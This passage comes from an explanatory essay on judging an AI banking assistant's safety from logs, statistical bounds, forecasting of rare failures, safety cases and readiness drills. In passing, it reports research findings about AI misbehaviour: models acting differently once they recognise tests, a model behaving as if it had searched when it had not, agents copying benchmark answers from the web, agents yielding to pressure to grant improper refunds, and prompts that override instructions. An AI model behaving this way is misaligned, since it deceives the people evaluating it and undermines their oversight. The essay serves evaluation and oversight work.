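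The bank can estimate the share by secretly adding known failures to the material its reviewers read. If it plants 50 and they find all 50, it can be 95% confident that they recognise at least 94% of failures like the planted ones. Staff who invent failures tend to invent obvious ones, so the estimate may not hold for subtler failures. Old complaints that underwriters have confirmed would make a better test.

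Some outcomes are hard to classify even for a careful reviewer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows it, the next few seconds of data usually show whether that was right. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. BankGPT's guardrail creates the same problem whenever it blocks an answer.

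Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with logs that count failures without recording their type. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers, but a coarse log would record only that there were four failures. They show that an assessor who makes cautious assumptions to allow for the missing detail can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The equivalent for a bank would be a log that uses one code, "bad answer", for both a needless refusal and a ruinous mortgage.

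### When failures are too costly to wait for

A bank might accept one unsuitable recommendation in 10,000 because it can compensate the customer, but failures that can kill must be much rarer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

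*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied the rule to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

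That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. The same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates.

Ten years later, the distance no longer looks impossible. Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about injuries in the five metropolitan areas it covers, but weaker evidence about driving elsewhere, because the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Reaching 275 million miles would satisfy the formula for deaths only if nobody had died and the software had stayed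 the same throughout.

Software can also be tested faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day and can process each test in a tenth of a second could meet their billion-to-one standard after about 16 months of testing. They thought this of little use for aircraft controls, which take ten or more inputs a second. BankGPT is closer to the favourable case, because the bank can run thousands of copies at once on invented customers.

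Judging the answers then becomes the difficult part. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment, and about whatever decides if each output is correct, more important. If a model grades BankGPT's advice to a million invented customers, the bank needs to know how often the grader is wrong before it can use the overall result.

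### Bringing in what else is known

Few assessors start with no opinion. BankGPT's developers have design documents and test results, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine these with the log. The assessor states a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing the log, and updates it with what the log shows. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a very strong prior can determine the conclusion by itself. To be confident of a million hours between failures after testing for only a thousand, an assessor would essentially have to believe it beforehand.

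Conservative Bayesian inference is a response to this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the mathematics finds the least favourable prior consistent with them. Suppose the bank's tests justify a confidence θ that BankGPT's failure rate is no higher than ε = 1 in 100,000. The bank wants to know how confident it can be, after *n* clean recommendations, that the rate is no higher than b = 1 in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly ε or just above *b*, which gives:

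confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

| Confidence before the log that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Confidence after 30,000 clean uses that it is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 98% |

Two banks with identical logs could therefore both reason correctly and still reach quite different conclusions. An auditor who sees the 98% should ask what the 80% was based on.

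*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied this approach to RAND's question about cars and found that no single prior is the most cautious for every purpose. For example, the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the lowest chance of future operation without failure. An assessor who reuses the worst-case prior from one question can therefore get an optimistic answer to another.

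All of these calculations assumed independent uses, which is doubtful for BankGPT. If most of the 30,000 customers were salaried first-time buyers asking much the same thing, the bank would learn little about anyone else from their conversations. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that when an assessor allows for such doubts, confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero.

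A system with a low but real failure rate should fail sooner or later if its tests are independent. After an extremely long clean run, the better explanation may be that the tests keep repeating the same easy case, so the run shows little about the true rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found an exception for systems that might contain no faults at all. Its example is a nuclear reactor's protection system that is simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident it is perfect. For such a system, clean tests can only raise confidence, although it levels off below certainty. Nobody could seriously claim that a language model might be free of faults, so the exception is unlikely to help a bank that uses one.

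### When the assistant or its users change

The bank may not know whether its assistant has stayed the same. In a large project to test agents under common conditions, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*) found that some providers replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice. A company that resells access to models could also serve a compressed version under the same name. The bank should restart its count of clean uses after such a swap, but it would keep adding to the old count if it didn't know about the change.

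Deliberate corrections raise the same question. Software engineers have long used reliability growth models, which estimate how a program improves as its developers fix faults. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated time between failures rose about 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Easily triggered faults tend to appear early, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Most of these models also assume that a fix does no harm. But rewording BankGPT's prompt template to stop one kind of bad advice could easily cause another, and only a further run of failure-free uses would show that it had not.

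Evidence gathered before a change can still be useful afterward. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a self-driving system moves to conditions with fewer difficult situations, so its assessor is 90% confident the new setting is no worse. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting to 200 from the new one raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. More old scenarios add almost nothing, because the assessor's doubts about whether the two settings are comparable limit how high confidence can go.

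BankGPT's wider release would test this comparison. The first users chose to try a new feature on the bank's website or app, and the next group may include more people with irregular incomes, debts or poor English. Adding a tool, such as email, would be an even larger change, because a record of 30,000 mortgage recommendations is no evidence about whether the assistant will send documents to the right person.

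The argument also fails against attackers, because they do not choose questions at random. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the mix of questions in the log, and an attacker can change that mix overnight. A prompt that makes BankGPT ignore its instructions may be so odd that no ordinary customer would ever type it, but once someone posts it on a forum, it could appear hundreds of times in a day.

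Staged release limits the damage when these assumptions fail. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator exposes few people at first and widens the release as safe operation accumulates. The feature flag that BankGPT's engineers already use would allow this. Staged release works best if each stage includes some of every kind of customer the next stage will add.

Another weakness of logs from tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI, this has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that a model labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each set of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Clean logs from real use are better evidence in this respect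 than clean logs from tests, but they can still mislead if a model mistakes an unusual real case for a test, or a test for reality.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Since 2025 researchers have tried to learn more from a small sample than how many failures it contains. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one in 2% of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this percentage for every question in a test set and study how the highest percentages grow as the set gets larger.

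They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to rise by a constant amount each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so a straight line through the top ten gives a forecast. The table uses invented figures for a bank that has tested 1,000 questions.

| Riskiest question in | Score | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
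| 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

Even if the bank has never seen a harmful answer to a customer, it could predict that a release to 100,000 people will probably include a question that produces a harmful answer more than a third of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

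Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real ones come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show why this matters. If one question in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million would probably include no such questions, while ten billion real uses would include about a hundred. If these questions differ in kind from the rest, the line through the test scores does not describe them. On real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest chance of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models tested.

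Schwarzer and Niekum's unusual remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, but those used a password game and a simple simulated maze, so the method is far from ready for use in a bank's assistant.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used logs directly to forecast more ordinary kinds of misbehaviour. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new, unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

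Most of the simulation's forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts had the right direction 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts were fixed before anyone looked at the results, assuming that nothing would change did about as well overall. The simulation was more useful for the categories that did change, where it was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11.

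The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5.

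The same graders measured the rates before and after release, so both rates would miss any misbehaviour that the graders cannot recognise. A good match therefore does not show that either rate was right. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

The method would still suit a bank whose provider announces a new model. Staff could put the 30,000 logged questions to the new version and compare its answers with the old ones before any customer used it. If the system were an agent, they would also have to simulate its tools. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's coding agent by having a model generate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original run, the code and similar past responses, another model could not tell the simulation from the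 real thing.

### Reading the logs behind a test score

Before an agent has users, the case for releasing it often rests on a benchmark score, the share of a standard set of tasks that it completes. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that concluding from this score that an agent is safe to release involves three separate inferences, and that evaluators should choose which one they are testing before they open the logs.

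| Target | Inference | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | From the score to real ability | The agent finds the answers online, or the task is faulty |
| External validity | From ability to usefulness in practice | Real users behave differently from simulated ones |
| Safety evaluation | From ability to safe use | The agent reaches the right result by a dangerous route |

The choice of target determines how much proof the evaluator needs. If the target is a rare and serious act, such as deleting a database, a few confirmed cases are enough, and the main danger is missing one. A claim that failure is more common when the system shows some habit requires accurate labels for every run, checked by people. If the claim is that the habit causes the failures, it also requires an experiment.

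Kirgis and colleagues tried this on a benchmark in which agents act as an airline's customer service staff. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. For 13 agents, the average share of tasks completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% after the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

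The correction may be somewhat one-sided because Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent had failed. This is a good way to find tasks that are unfairly hard but a poor way to find ones that are too easy, so some faults that inflate the scores may remain.

Their other result matters more to a bank. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A company that chose between them on the overall score alone would have missed this difference.

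The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had already shown that outcomes can hide how an agent behaved. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used models to inspect logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers also learned from the logs that one agent's software in their own setup had leaked test data, so they discarded that agent's results.

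Log analysis of this kind mainly strengthens the premise that reviewers would recognise a failure. It can also identify weaknesses, such as giving in to pressure, that are likely to carry over to real use, but it cannot make up for the missing users. Kirgis and colleagues accept that their method relies on models as judges, which may make mistakes, but defend it as a useful signal at a reasonable cost.

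### Arguing for safety in advance

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. The people writing it start from the claim they need to establish and ask what would support it, while people reviewing logs start from whatever the software happened to record. A safety case for BankGPT might include the following steps.

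| Claim | Main evidence | What the log can add |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely recommends an unsuitable mortgage | Tests on varied invented customers | A clean record, with a measured recognition rate |
| No customer gets a mortgage before a loan officer checks it | The design of the application process | The time and author of each check |
| Officers catch most bad recommendations | Exercises with known bad recommendations | How long officers spend on each case |
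| The bank will notice if the model changes | A contract with the provider and regular repeat tests | The version recorded for each answer |

The officer provides a second barrier, so the case does not depend on the assistant being nearly perfect. If the assistant gives bad advice once in 1,000 cases and officers miss one bad recommendation in 100, only one customer in 100,000 would get an unsuitable mortgage.

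That multiplication is valid only if BankGPT and the officer fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, hoping that the programs would not share errors. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A divorced customer with two recorded incomes might confuse both BankGPT and the officer. If officers miss half of the assistant's errors, one case in 2,000 gets past both, fifty times as many as the multiplication gives. The bank should therefore test officers on the assistant's actual mistakes.

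A safety case can also be written to justify a decision that managers have already made. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that safety standards recommend good engineering practices although little hard evidence shows how much those practices improve the chances of success. A long list of procedures followed may then be treated as proof. One safeguard, which Salako and Muhammad mention as part of an approach called Assurance 2.0, is to list *defeaters*, the specific reasons the argument might be wrong, and answer each one.

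Operating logs are a good source of defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. For example, a single approval four seconds after the file arrived is a good reason to doubt that loan officers check each recommendation, while thousands of clean conversations add only a little support for that claim. A bank that writes a safety case before release should decide at the same time which log entries would make it withdraw the assistant, because agreeing on them will be harder once customers depend on the assistant.

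### Readiness for emergencies that have not happened

Operational readiness is the ability of the whole service, including the system, its staff and their procedures, to run and to respond to failures. BankGPT could lack it even after a year of excellent advice, for example if the bank were unable to switch it off. Logs show only how the service responded to demands that arose, so if the bank has never had to restore an earlier version quickly, its log contains no evidence about whether it could.

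For equipment that must work only in an emergency, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring the probability of failure on demand, with a nuclear reactor's shutdown system as their example. Only the occasions when the system is called on count towards the estimate, however many quiet days pass between them. Drills create such occasions, so the rule of three applies to them too. After 20 successful rollback drills, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of rollbacks would fail. Getting the figure below 1% would take about 300 drills, which few banks would run, so rollback procedures should be simple enough to inspect as well as test.

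Three kinds of exercise would cover most of what the bank needs to know:

- In a *rollback drill*, staff restore the previous model, prompt template and tools together, then confirm that the old version is answering customers.
- In an *incident exercise*, someone plants a harmful recommendation without warning and measures how long staff take to notice it, stop the assistant and identify other affected customers.
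- In a *timed reconstruction*, someone picks a conversation from six months ago, and staff who had no part in the release have to establish which version answered, under which settings and with whose approval.

Each stage needs to be timed separately. In the UK test of July 2026, AISI was slow to notice the misbehaviour but quick to stop it, so more practice at stopping agents would have made little difference. Reporting needs practice too, as the delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach suggests. A bank might reconstruct an event in two days and still spend two weeks deciding who should tell the regulator.

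A practice reconstruction can reveal that a log has expired, that the vendor's support desk cannot find its copy, or that only one engineer knows how to match the identifiers. The bank should check the answers against an outside source, such as the provider's records, since staff could otherwise reconstruct the wrong version quickly and confidently. People perform better when they expect an exercise, so unannounced exercises at inconvenient times give a fairer picture.

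Little research has measured whether audit trails make operators behave more carefully. It seems plausible that a manager who has to sign an approval will read the report first, but the survey by Chappidi and colleagues found that some employees evade record-keeping. The experiments on approvals changed what reviewers saw but did not test whether reviewers decide differently when they know someone will later examine their decisions.

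A bank with many branches could test whether a full audit trail helps loan officers reject unsuitable AI recommendations. It could introduce the trail in half of its branches, chosen at random, plant the same unsuitable recommendations in every branch, and compare how many the loan officers approve. Comparing reported incidents would be a mistake, because branches with better records would probably discover more of their own failures and look worse.
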